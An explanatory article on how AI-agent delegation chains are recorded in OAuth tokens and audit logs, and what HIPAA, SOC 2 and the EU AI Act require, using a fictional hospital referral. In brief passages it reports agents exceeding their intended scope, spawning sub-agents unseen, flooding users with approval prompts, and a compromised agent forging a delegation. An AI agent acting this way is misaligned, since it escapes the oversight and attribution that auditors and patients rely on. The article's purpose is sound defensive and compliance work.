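# Delegation-chain records for AI agents: audit trails, human approval and hop counts

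## What a delegation chain is and what auditors ask of it

A delegation chain is the ordered list of steps by which authority passes from a person or organisation to the software that finally acts on it. Such chains are older than AI. For example, a photo-printing website that fetches a customer's pictures from another company's storage service acts on authority the customer gave it. An AI agent is software, usually driven by a language model, that takes actions for someone and may pass work to other software. Agents have made delegation chains longer and harder to follow. After a few handovers, anyone trying to connect the program that accessed the data to the person it was acting for depends on the records kept by the systems in between.

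The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. A service is a system that holds data or carries out operations, such as a database or a mail server. To use a service, an agent presents an access token, a signed, short-lived credential. An authorization server checks requests and issues these tokens. Much of this traffic follows OAuth, a family of standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). A hop is one transfer of authority from one party to the next, and the delegation chain is the ordered sequence of hops, starting from the principal.

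Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that delegation among agents also branches and merges, so it forms a graph rather than a single line. The chain behind any one action is a path through that graph, or sometimes several.

### A referral at a hospital

Take a fictional hospital where a physician, dr-rao, uses agents for paperwork. One morning's events run as follows.

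| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:55 | dr-rao asks referral-agent to prepare a referral for a patient |
| 09:56 | referral-agent delegates the patient's history to records-agent |
| 09:57 | records-agent delegates the blood results to lab-agent |
| 09:58 | lab-agent reads the results from lab-system |
| 10:02 | dr-rao approves sending the finished letter |

The physician never mentioned blood results and may never have heard of lab-agent. Even so, lab-agent had to show lab-system something at 09:58.

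In a careful set-up, each agent shows a token of its own. At each hop, an agent goes to the hospital's authorization server and trades a token it already holds for a new one, which names the new actor and works only at the service where that actor needs it. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, standardised this trade in January 2020 as OAuth token exchange. Many deployments skip it. According to an O'Reilly article by a developer of one of the proposed remedies, the next agent then either reuses the original token, which gives it more access than its task needs, or carries no token, so nobody can track it.

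### Delegation and impersonation

Whether a record can show the chain depends on whether the agent acts by impersonation or by delegation, a distinction Jones and colleagues draw at the start of their standard. Under impersonation, the agent receives the principal's rights, and whoever receives the token cannot tell the agent from the principal. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both parties, so the service can see that one is acting for the other.

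The entries below show how lab-system might log the 09:58 read under four arrangements. All the details, including the patient number and the account name svc-clinical, are fictional.

```
# impersonation
09:58  READ blood-results  patient=4471  user=dr-rao

# delegation
09:58  READ blood-results  patient=4471  user=dr-rao  actor=lab-agent

# delegation, with the earlier actors kept
09:58  READ blood-results  patient=4471  user=dr-rao  actor=lab-agent
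       via=records-agent,referral-agent

# shared service account
09:58  READ blood-results  patient=4471  user=svc-clinical
```

An auditor who reads the impersonation line will wrongly conclude that a physician opened the results in person, even though no system malfunctioned. The authorization server may keep its own record of the impersonation, but the standard does not require it to. The shared-account line identifies software but not the physician, and if referral-agent, records-agent and lab-agent all log in as svc-clinical, the line does not show which one acted.

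Support for token exchange does not guarantee records that name both the principal and the agent. If a request contains only the principal's token, the result can only be impersonation, because the server has no second identity to record. The token that identifies the agent is optional, and even when the agent supplies it, the server's policy decides whether the new token will name both. Someone judging a hospital's records therefore has to check how the authorization server is configured, as well as what the product supports.

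Impersonation often happens without anyone deciding to use it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post by staff of the US standards institute, describes people who share their passwords with agents because it is quick, and developers who run agents on a laptop under their own user account. In both cases, the logs record the agent's actions under a person's name.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 for *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026). Agents use shared service accounts in 43% of organisations and may operate under a human user's identity in 31%. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), a news report on the same survey, adds that 36% give an agent a dedicated identity. The figures overlap because many organisations do several of these at once. Some 68% cannot clearly tell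 human activity from agent activity. Aembit, which sells access management for software, sponsored the survey and has a commercial interest in an alarming number, but 68% is not surprising given how many organisations let agents use shared accounts or human identities.

### The three questions

An auditor, privacy officer or patient's lawyer who looks up the 09:58 entry will want to know who authorised the read, whether a human was in the loop, and how many hops there were between dr-rao and the agent that performed it.

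A useful answer to the first question names the principal at the start and shows, for each later party, what authority it received and from whom. For the lab read, "dr-rao" is a fair reply in one sense, since every later step descends from the physician's request. But dr-rao asked for a referral. Records-agent decided that the referral needed blood results, and lab-agent decided which results to fetch. The article from O'Reilly gives an office example, in which an email agent reads a financial report while sending highlights to colleagues. In most current systems, no one would have explicitly authorised that.

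*AI Identity* (2026), a paper on gaps in the standards, claims that once one agent has delegated to a second and the second to a third, the question of who authorised the final action "has no answer in any production system". It is hard to see how anyone could establish that for every system in use. Surapani and colleagues, writing a few months later, make a more cautious claim that is still enough to worry an auditor. They say that few documented deployments reliably make each consequential action traceable to a human, keep it within what that human delegated, and leave it open to challenge afterwards.

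Whether a human was in the loop can differ from one action to the next. At 10:02, dr-rao approved sending the letter, but the lab read had happened four minutes earlier, and no person had looked at it beforehand. A record with a single field, such as "human approved: yes", would be true of the letter but misleading about the read. Even a recorded approval may mean little if the agent asks for permission too often. NIST compares such agents to attackers who flood a user's phone with login prompts until the user taps "allow" to make them stop.

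The hop count is a proxy for distance from the original intent. The chain from dr-rao to lab-agent has three hops if the physician's own request counts as one. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a draft proposal that the IETF has not adopted, defines a hop as a transfer from one agent to another, which gives only two. Auditors need to settle which definition applies before they base a finding on a limit of "no more than two hops".

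One reason to set such a limit is the "accountability vacuum" that *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of in long chains, where users cannot reasonably be expected to audit an agent many steps removed that they did not choose. The paper proposes breaks in the chain at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. Both options require a record of how long the chain has become.

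### Other uses, and a warning

Automated systems also use chain records, without an auditor watching. In anomaly detection, software compares each new chain with the usual ones and raises an alarm if one is unusual, for example if lab-agent suddenly starts taking requests from a billing program that has never called it before. In trust scoring, software grades each request, perhaps on the length of its chain and whether the agents in it are familiar, and a service may refuse a low-scoring request or ask for a fresh approval. Organisations need this kind of help. *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a survey by the security vendor Delinea, which asked about the most recent time an AI tool or agent exceeded its intended scope. Fewer than one in five organisations caught the problem while it was happening, and respondents often needed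 a day or longer.

In February 2026 Chiradeep Chhaya wrote to the IETF's OAuth working group, which maintains these standards, listing what people now use delegation history for. The list included audit-trail integrity, which Chhaya linked to HIPAA (the US health-privacy law) and SOC 2 (a type of audit report on companies that run services for others). It also included policy enforcement, with the human-in-the-loop and hop-count questions as examples, along with anomaly detection, trust scoring and compliance reporting. Chhaya warned that the standard's chain data was not built for these uses, and that a compromised agent in the middle of a chain could obtain a properly signed token for a delegation that never took place.

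The standard's text supports the first half of that warning. Jones and colleagues call the list of earlier actors a "history trail" and label it "informational only". A service that receives a token must base its access decision on the principal, the current actor and the token's other main fields, and ignore the earlier actors. The standard therefore forbids lab-system from counting the earlier actors in a token and rejecting requests with too many. The prohibition covers only access decisions, so an auditor may read the trail. But Jones and colleagues did not expect anything important to depend on the trail, and they did not require anyone to check that its steps fit together.

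### Why agents make the questions harder

Hospitals and banks have run software under service accounts for decades, and auditors know how to deal with it. A nightly job that copies lab results into a billing system runs the same program against the same two databases every night. To find out who authorised it, an auditor looks up who approved the job. Of the changes that Surapani and colleagues identify with agents, the largest is that an agent works out at run time which operations its task requires and which tools to use. No approved document specifies that records-agent will call lab-agent at 09:57. The call happened because a language model, given the word "referral", inferred that a referral should include blood results. The set of things an agent can do may also grow without any change to its code, because someone adds a tool to the list it chooses from.

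When agents make choices at run time, the purpose of the original request also gradually gets lost. An agent that passes on work usually summarises it, and the next agent sees only the summary. Suppose records-agent asks for "blood results" and lab-agent fetches fifteen years of them, including a test irrelevant to the referral. Each token is valid and each agent did what the previous one asked, but dr-rao would not have agreed to the outcome. Surapani and colleagues describe such actions as authenticated but detached in meaning from the original authorisation. Even an accurate list of names will not reveal the problem unless it also shows what each party asked for.

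Agents can also create other agents. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agentic AI with counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and named "accountability gaps" among the risks. According to the guidance, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre hosts, some systems can create sub-agents on their own for particular sub-tasks. Liu and colleagues observe that this can happen without the user's awareness, and that current OAuth mechanisms define no way to pause a delegation and ask the user. A sub-agent may exist for under a minute, but what it did to a patient's record is permanent. If lab-agent had been such a temporary worker, an auditor who found its name in the log six months later could not trace it unless someone had also recorded which system created it, who operated that system, and what the worker was allowed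 to do.

The last difficulty is that the work crosses organisational boundaries. Suppose lab-system belongs to an outside laboratory. The laboratory's server may trust the hospital's platform and accept its token without learning that dr-rao exists, because the token proves a right of access and need not contain the whole chain. The hospital may prefer this, since a full chain would disclose the names of its staff and the design of its internal systems. Surapani and colleagues list as unresolved both how much of the chain to reveal and whose evidence assigns responsibility when something goes wrong. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reduces the investigation in such cases to which organisation released this exact output and whether the organisation before it in the chain had authorised that particular handover. Ordinary access credentials need not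 establish either.

Official guidance on agent delegation is at an early stage. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to handle authority that agents exercise on someone's behalf, how to tie an agent's identity to a human's for approvals, and how to trace actions back to human authorisation. These are close to the auditor's first two questions. The proposed project would begin with agents inside a single enterprise, where an organisation has more control over what its systems record, and would leave external agents from untrusted sources for later.

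## What HIPAA, SOC 2 and the EU AI Act require a record to show

While NIST works through those questions, auditors have to judge agent records against rules written without chains of agents in mind. HIPAA's Security Rule dates from 2003 and binds US hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. SOC 2 is a report, rather than a law, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls. Many customers ask for one before they sign a contract. The EU AI Act regulates AI, but its duties on logging and human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk.

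HIPAA, SOC 2 and the EU AI Act contain general duties, such as telling users apart, recording activity and reviewing the records, but none of them mentions delegation chains. Any requirement about lab-agent or records-agent is an inference from those duties, and some of the inferences are much better supported than others.

### HIPAA: users and logs

The Security Rule applies to "covered entities", which include hospitals, and to "business associates", companies that handle patient data on a covered entity's behalf. If the hospital in the example rents the platform its agents run on, the platform's vendor is a business associate. The rule protects electronic protected health information (ePHI), roughly any digital data that links an identifiable patient to their health or care.

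The government's online edition of the rule, eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, labels each detailed specification either "required" or "addressable". A hospital must implement every required one. For an addressable one, it must assess whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate in its environment. If not, it must write down why and adopt an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. An auditor who finds an addressable measure missing should therefore ask for the written reason. Beyond this, hospitals choose their own security measures, taking into account their size, their technology, the cost and the likely risks, which is why the rule never specifies what a log entry must look like.

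**Unique user identification, 164.312(a)(2)(i).** Under this required specification in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, an organisation must "assign a unique name and/or number for identifying and tracking user identity". A hospital clearly fails to do this if several staff members log in as svc-clinical. It is less clear whether the requirement covers AI agents, because the rule defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access" and leaves open whether a program is an entity. However, the specification is part of the access control standard, which allows access only to "persons or software programs" that have the necessary rights.

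Giving each agent its own identifier is the safer course, although one could read HIPAA to mean that programs need access rights but only people and organisations need unique names. On that reading, lab-agent and records-agent could share an account, as nightly jobs often do. But if lab-system cannot tell the two agents apart, it cannot give them different rights, and nobody can check afterwards which of them used a right. NIST also recommends a separate identifier for each agent, bound to the user or system that operates it, but as good security practice rather than as an interpretation of HIPAA.

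The stronger objection to impersonation comes from 164.312(d), which requires the hospital to verify that a person or entity seeking access "is the one claimed". When lab-agent presents a token that identifies it only as dr-rao, lab-system validates the token and accepts a false claim of identity. The resulting entry, "user=dr-rao", still meets a narrow reading of the requirement for a unique name.

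**Audit controls, 164.312(b).** The hospital must have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems that "contain or use" ePHI. The standard has no implementation specifications, so no part of it is addressable. A log needs enough content for someone to examine the activity, but the rule does not list required fields or mention actors, purposes or approvals. In the commentary reproduced in Bricker's *HIPAA Security Regulations*, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added little detail, adopting its own proposal that organisations record and examine system activity.

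The standard covers systems that "contain or use" ePHI. Lab-system contains ePHI, so its log falls under the standard. So does the agent platform's, because the blood results pass through it. The authorization server is a harder case because it processes each token exchange but may hold only account names, permissions and times. The rule defines an information system as an interconnected set of resources under the same direct management control that shares common functionality. A hospital's authorization server probably fits that definition, along with the clinical systems it protects, but a hospital could dispute this. If an outside laboratory runs lab-system, the laboratory has its own system and its own duty to log, and this standard does not oblige either organisation to join the two logs.

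HIPAA's activity review rule, 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D), requires the hospital to regularly review records such as audit logs, access reports and security incident reports, but it sets no interval. HHS lists the review as one of four required specifications under the security management process, which is meant to prevent, detect, contain and correct violations.

Poor attribution does the most harm when someone reviews the log. If agents impersonate physicians, the log might show dr-rao opening 400 patient records in one morning. A reviewer will either question a physician who did nothing unusual or, after a few such cases, learn to ignore the pattern. The hospital would then miss a staff member browsing records without a reason, even though it logged every event and reviewed the log on schedule.

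### Whether HIPAA's integrity and retention rules reach the logs

The integrity standard, 164.312(c)(1), requires policies and procedures that protect ePHI from improper alteration or destruction. Its only specification is addressable and concerns mechanisms to corroborate that nobody has altered or destroyed ePHI without authority. The standard does not mention logs.

Some log entries are themselves health information, so HIPAA's integrity standard protects them against tampering. The 09:58 entry links patient 4471 to a blood test, so a hospital should treat it as ePHI. The authorization server's entry for the 09:57 hop may hold only the agents' names, the service and the time. If so, the standard does not cover it, and the record of how lab-agent got access may have no legal protection against tampering.

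HIPAA gives a hospital an indirect reason to protect its logs. The hospital must carry out a risk analysis and guard against reasonably anticipated threats to the security of its electronic protected health information (ePHI). Any hospital should anticipate that an intruder who can edit logs could hide a theft of patient data. A hospital that let its agents rewrite the log of their own actions would also find its risk analysis hard to defend. This is a good argument for tamper-evident logs, in which later changes can be detected, but the duty depends on the hospital's own assessment of risk, and the hospital chooses the remedy.

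The eCFR's *Policies and procedures and documentation requirements*, 164.316(b), requires an organisation to keep its written security policies and procedures, and the record of any action, activity or assessment that the Security Rule requires it to document. It must keep them for six years from their creation or from the date they were last in effect, whichever is later. Raw audit logs are not among these documents, although many summaries say that HIPAA requires six years of them. The audit controls standard requires the hospital to record activity, and the rule uses the word "document" elsewhere, for particular things.

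Several of the things that the rule does require hospitals to document bear on agents:

- The outcome of any security incident. The rule defines an incident to include attempted or successful unauthorised access, so if the hospital concludes that lab-agent had no right to the results, it must document what happened and keep that document for six years. The log entries behind it are the obvious evidence to keep with it.
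- A user's right of access to a system, under an addressable specification on establishing and modifying access. If lab-agent counts as a user, this covers the decision to give it standing access to lab-system.
- The reason for not adopting an addressable measure.

There are also practical reasons to keep the logs themselves for six years. HHS can begin a penalty case up to six years after a violation, and a hospital that deleted its logs after 90 days will have little evidence for its defense. HIPAA's Privacy Rule also entitles patients to ask for a list of certain disclosures over the previous six years. The list can omit disclosures for treatment, so it would not normally include dr-rao's referral letter. But the hospital would need to show that an agent's disclosure was for treatment, and the record of what dr-rao asked for is the natural evidence.

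HIPAA does require a chain of contracts. A hospital may let a business associate handle ePHI only under a written contract in which the associate agrees to comply with the Security Rule and report security incidents. The associate must obtain the same commitments from any subcontractor. If the agent platform's vendor sends patient data to another company that runs the language model, the vendor needs a contract with that company. The hospital doesn't need one, because the rule expressly relieves it of obtaining assurances from a subcontractor. This chain of contracts mirrors a delegation chain between organisations, with each party answerable for the next, so an auditor can compare the two. If the platform's log shows data going to a company with which the vendor has no contract, that is a finding under the rule's existing text, regardless of how "agent" is defined.

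### The proposed changes to HIPAA

HHS proposed a much stricter HIPAA Security Rule in a notice published on 6 January 2025, and two of the changes would directly affect agents. The first would remove most of the distinction between required and addressable specifications, so hospitals could no longer decline a measure by documenting a reason. The second would require a unique identifier for each technology asset, including software, as well as for each user, so lab-agent would probably need its own identifier.

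The law firm McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government's regulatory agenda previously projected final action on the proposal for May 2026. HHS has also moved the rule from the "final rule stage" to "long term actions", and it can change its projected dates again, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal. The proposal is still a draft, and healthcare organisations continue to operate under the existing rule, as Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) points out.

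### SOC 2: an accountant's opinion

In the example, the vendor of the agent platform or an outside laboratory would undergo the SOC 2 examination, and the hospital would read the report. The examined company's management describes its system and asserts that its controls meet the Trust Services Criteria, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes. An independent accountant examines that assertion and gives an opinion. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. If the controls fall short, the accountant qualifies the opinion, and customers decide how to respond.

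SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and their results. A vendor could get a clean Type 1 opinion by showing that its platform is designed to issue tokens naming both dr-rao and lab-agent. Only a Type 2 report would include evidence that the platform did so in daily use, though the accountant usually tests only a sample of events.

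The criteria describe outcomes, and each company selects the controls that achieve them. Six bear most directly on agents.

| Criterion | Subject | Evidence it might call for in the example |
|---|---|---|
| CC6.1 | Access controls that protect information | Lab-system identifies lab-agent before it releases results |
| CC6.2 | Registering and authorising users before they get credentials, and removing credentials afterwards | Who registered lab-agent, and when its credentials ended |
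| CC6.3 | Granting and changing access by role, with least privilege and separation of duties | Why lab-agent may read fifteen years of results |
| CC7.2 | Monitoring for anomalies and analysing them | An alert when a billing program first calls lab-agent |
| CC7.3 | Deciding whether a security event is an incident, and responding | The file on what the vendor did about that alert |
| CC8.1 | Authorising, testing and approving changes | Approval for adding a tool to records-agent's list |

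The SOC 2 criterion CC6.2 is hard to apply to agents that create other agents. It requires a company to register and authorise users before issuing them credentials, and no one can do this by hand for each sub-agent that exists for under a minute. A vendor can approve a type of sub-agent in advance, with fixed limits, and have the platform register each instance automatically as it starts. The accountant can test this if the platform's log links each instance to the approved type.

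CC8.1 also takes some interpretation. It covers changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures, which clearly includes new versions of the program code. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its written instructions, its language model and the tools it can use. Adding a tool to records-agent's list may widen its reach more than a month of ordinary code changes would. A careful vendor will bring all of these under its change procedure. If the vendor's system description doesn't mention them, a customer should ask whether they are covered, because the accountant may have tested only the code.

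The SOC 2 criteria set no retention period. The vendor needs enough evidence for the accountant to test the whole period a Type 2 report covers. Beyond that, how long the vendor keeps records depends on its policies and contracts.

A SOC 2 report can mislead a hospital in two ways. The vendor may exclude its own suppliers from the examination, so the auditor's opinion would not cover, for example, the company that runs the language model. The report also lists controls that the vendor expects its customers to operate, which might well include configuring the authorization server to name both the user and the agent. If the hospital never did this, its log can show dr-rao reading blood results in person when an agent read them, even if the auditor found no problems with the vendor's controls.

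### Whether either regime requires chain integrity

The HIPAA Security Rule requires organizations to identify users uniquely, record and examine activity, and review the records. A separate identifier for each agent follows fairly directly from those duties. Protecting the logs from tampering follows less directly, since it depends on the hospital's risk analysis. A duty to record every hop in a delegation chain, or to check that the recorded hops happened, is a much more remote inference. The rule's text therefore does not support the broad claims of people who design security tools for agents, who often describe audit-trail integrity as a HIPAA and SOC 2 requirement and sometimes extend the claim to the delegation chain. The word "agent" appears in the rule's clause about group health plans, but in the older legal sense of a party who acts for another.

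Under SOC 2, what a record must show depends on what the vendor has promised. The criteria refer throughout to the vendor's objectives, which include its commitments to customers. If the vendor's system description states that every agent action is traceable to the user who started it, the accountant has to examine whether the controls deliver that. If the vendor makes no such commitment, it can meet all six criteria with a record that identifies only the last agent. A hospital that wants the full chain recorded should therefore require it in the contract and ask for the commitment to appear in the system description.

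A better argument for the claim depends on how an organisation chooses to comply. Suppose lab-system's log shows only svc-clinical, and the hospital defends itself with the chain in its token records, which leads back to dr-rao. The chain is then the hospital's means of tracking user identity, which is a required specification. If the chain is false, or somebody could have altered it unnoticed, the hospital is not tracking user identity. HIPAA does not require the hospital to rely on a chain, but a hospital that does so needs the chain to be accurate.

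An auditor's finding is much harder to dismiss if it names the requirement that was not met and uses the weak delegation chain as evidence. If the finding is "The delegation chain lacks integrity", the hospital could reply that no rule requires it. A stronger finding is "The hospital cannot attribute the 09:58 read to a user, contrary to 164.312(a)(2)(i)".

### The EU AI Act: logs and human oversight

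The AI Act applies to systems on the EU market and to systems whose output people use in the EU, so a US hospital with a clinic in Dublin could fall under it. Some systems count as high-risk because the Act's Annex III lists their use, such as emergency patient triage or decisions on eligibility for public healthcare, and others because they form part of a product that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that drafts a referral letter probably falls outside both groups, but referral-agent would probably become high-risk if it began to rank emergency patients by urgency.

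Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to build in automatic event logging over the system's lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify situations in which the system may present a risk and to monitor the system in use. These rules are meant to make the system's functioning traceable, and they do not list the principal or the intermediate agents among the things to record. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which include face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and which people verified the result.

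**Article 14** requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, override its output and stop it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

None of this requires a person to approve each action. If referral-agent were a high-risk system, its read at 09:58 would not break Article 14 merely because no person had approved it. Compliance would depend on whether someone could have seen what the agents were doing and stopped them. The approval at 10:02 would help to show oversight but would not prove it on its own. For remote biometric identification, the Act goes further and requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some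 police and border uses. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a record of approvals, but it gives a hospital no guidance on how to log one.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act covers providers, and Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. Providers and deployers must both keep the system's automatic logs for a period appropriate to its purpose and for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. An auditor can ask for that assignment in writing, with names.

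Two limits in these articles matter for delegation chains. First, the minimum retention period for logs is six months, so an auditor who arrives in the seventh month may find that the organisation has lawfully deleted them all. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, so here too the documentation can outlast the logs. Second, each organisation has to keep only the logs under its own control. When authority passes from the hospital to an outside laboratory, each keeps its own part of the record, and the Act requires neither to combine them.

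These duties do not yet apply. The Act originally set them to start on 2 August 2026 for systems on the Annex III list and on 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An organisation that buys an agent platform now on a contract of several years will still be using it when the duties take effect, which is a reason to check the platform's logging today.

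Of the three regimes, only the AI Act requires human oversight, and only for high-risk systems. HIPAA has an addressable specification on supervision, but it covers "workforce members", meaning staff and others who work under the organisation's direct control. The closest SOC 2 criterion, CC8.1, requires approval of changes to a system, not of the actions the system takes. If a vendor adopts human approval as one of its controls, the accountant will test whether people gave it. None of the three regimes defines what makes an approval meaningful.

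### Where US guidance stands

The February 2026 concept paper comes from a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working demonstrations from commercial products. Booth and colleagues asked the public, among other questions, how to make agents log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Their question suggests that existing rules had not settled the matter.

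The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) covers a conference where Ryan Galluzzo, NIST's identity lead, described the response. The centre received around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Commenters disagreed over whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones, and more of them preferred extensions. Galluzzo also said that standards are normally much more mature when the centre begins this kind of work. The reporter judged that the market has ideas about how to deliver and trace evidence but has not settled what evidence to require, or when.

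NIST has since posted a summary of the comments to the project's online resource hub. It now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI, so anyone searching for these documents will need both abbreviations.) NCCoE has also widened the project beyond single enterprises to cover consumer uses, which matters to hospitals because patients may soon send their own agents to request records.

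The most concrete product so far is a list of ten principles that NIST published on 27 October 2026 in the blog post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), the tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. Its actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident trail that it cannot alter. The tenets come much closer to a delegation-chain requirement than anything in HIPAA or the SOC 2 criteria, but NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The project is due to end with a practice guide that includes example systems built in the centre's laboratories.

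All of this is voluntary for a private hospital, but it may affect HIPAA penalties. Since 2021, US law has required HHS to consider, when setting those penalties, whether an organisation had recognised security practices in place for the previous twelve months. These include some practices that NIST develops, but it is unclear whether HHS would count the tenets. Until the practice guide appears, an auditor can use the tenets to recommend improvements but has to base findings on the evidence in this table.

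| Audit question | HIPAA Security Rule | SOC 2 | EU AI Act (high-risk systems only, from December 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the action? | A unique identifier for each user, logs of activity in systems that hold or use ePHI, and proof of regular review. Documented access rights are addressable. No duty to record intermediate agents | Evidence that the company's own controls on credentials and access worked (CC6.1 to CC6.3). The full chain only if the company has committed to it | Automatic logs that make the system's functioning traceable, kept for at least six months. No duty to name the principal |
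| Was a human in the loop? | None. The supervision specification concerns staff | None, unless the company lists human approval among its controls | A design that lets people monitor, override and stop the system, and competent people assigned to do so. Verification of individual results only for remote biometric identification |
| How many hops were there? | None | None, unless the company has set a limit as one of its controls | None |

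## Recording each hop in the access token

HIPAA, SOC 2 and the EU AI Act let system builders choose the format of a delegation chain. The standard format in OAuth is the act claim, which Jones and colleagues defined along with token exchange. A claim is a named field in a token. The tokens in this section are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which store their claims in JSON, a plain-text notation of names and values. The issuer normally signs them.

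### The request for a new token

When dr-rao asks for the referral at 09:55, referral-agent holds two tokens. One comes from the physician's sign-in, and the other identifies referral-agent itself. Decoded, and without their issue and expiry times, they look like this:

```
# subject token: who the work is for
{
  "iss": "hospital-auth",
  "aud": "hospital-auth",
  "sub": "dr-rao",
  "scope": "history labs",
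  "may_act": { "sub": "referral-agent" }
}

# actor token: who will do the work
{
  "iss": "hospital-auth",
  "aud": "hospital-auth",
  "sub": "referral-agent"
}
```

Here iss is the issuer, aud is the audience (the system that should accept the token), sub is the subject and scope lists the permissions. Referral-agent sends both tokens to the hospital's authorization server in one request. With the standard's long identifiers shortened, the request contains:

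```
grant_type          token-exchange
subject_token       (dr-rao's token)
subject_token_type  jwt
actor_token         (referral-agent's token)
actor_token_type    jwt
audience            records-agent
scope               history labs
```

Only the first three lines are compulsory in every exchange.

The server normally starts by authenticating the software that sent the request. Jones and colleagues leave this to each deployment, but warn that without it anyone who steals a token can trade it for others. The server must then validate the subject token, and the actor token if there is one. For a JWT, that usually means checking the signature, issuer and expiry time, although the exact criteria depend on the type of token. The server also applies the hospital's policy on whether referral-agent may act for dr-rao at records-agent with these permissions. If either token is invalid or the policy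 forbids the request, the server must return an error.

The standard does not require the server to check that the two tokens belong to the same piece of work, so false chains are possible. The section on checking whether a recorded chain really happened covers this problem.

### The token after each hop

If the request passes, the server issues a token for use at records-agent:

```
# referral-agent's token, from the 09:55 hop
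{
  "iss": "hospital-auth",
  "aud": "records-agent",
  "sub": "dr-rao",
  "scope": "history labs",
  "act": { "sub": "referral-agent" }
}
```

Referral-agent shows this token to records-agent at 09:56. Records-agent cannot pass it on to lab-agent, because the audience is wrong, so it makes an exchange of its own. The token it has just received becomes the subject token, and its own identity token becomes the actor token. The server keeps dr-rao as the subject, puts records-agent in the act claim, and moves referral-agent one level down:

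```
# records-agent's token, from the 09:56 hop
{
  "iss": "hospital-auth",
  "aud": "lab-agent",
  "sub": "dr-rao",
  "scope": "labs",
  "act": {
    "sub": "records-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "referral-agent" }
  }
}
```

At 09:57 lab-agent receives that token and repeats the procedure. This is the token it shows to lab-system at 09:58:

```
# lab-agent's token, from the 09:57 hop
{
  "iss": "hospital-auth",
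  "aud": "lab-system",
  "sub": "dr-rao",
  "scope": "labs",
  "act": {
    "sub": "lab-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "records-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "referral-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The token's top-level `sub` is the principal, dr-rao. The outermost `act` is the current actor, lab-agent, and each nested `act` goes back one hop, ending with the first agent, referral-agent. Because the principal appears next to the most recent actor, a hasty reader may conclude that dr-rao handed the work straight to lab-agent. The chronological order starts with dr-rao, then runs from the innermost `act` outwards.

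The nested entries hold only identities. Jones and colleagues exclude expiry times and audiences from the act claim because those describe a token, not an actor. So the final token does not show when records-agent took over, or that referral-agent's token also covered the patient's history. None of the tokens recorded what each agent asked the next one to do. If the hospital wants the times and permissions of the earlier hops, its authorization server has to log every exchange, since the earlier tokens may expire within minutes and no system has to keep them.

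After an exchange, the old and new tokens are also largely independent. If the hospital cancels dr-rao's token at 09:57, lab-agent's token keeps working until it expires, unless the hospital has built a way to pass the cancellation on. Without one, the 09:58 read would carry the name of a physician whose token was no longer valid.

The number of levels need not match the number of agents. Binula, a developer implementing the standard, described a case on the OAuth mailing list in which one actor exchanges a token twice, for instance to narrow its permissions before another call. The server added a level each time, so the same identifier appeared as both the current and the earlier actor. The standard does not specify whether servers should keep or merge such repeats.

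### What may_act restricts

In the first listing, dr-rao's token contains a may_act claim that names referral-agent as the one party allowed to act for dr-rao. If a billing agent obtained the token and submitted it with its own actor token, the server could compare the billing agent's name with the one in the claim and refuse. The claim can also restrict impersonation by naming the software allowed to exchange the token.

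This protection depends on the hospital, because the standard does not require a token to carry may_act and describes the check as something the server can do. The claim also covers identity only, so the ordinary scope and expiry time have to limit what referral-agent may do as dr-rao's actor, and for how long.

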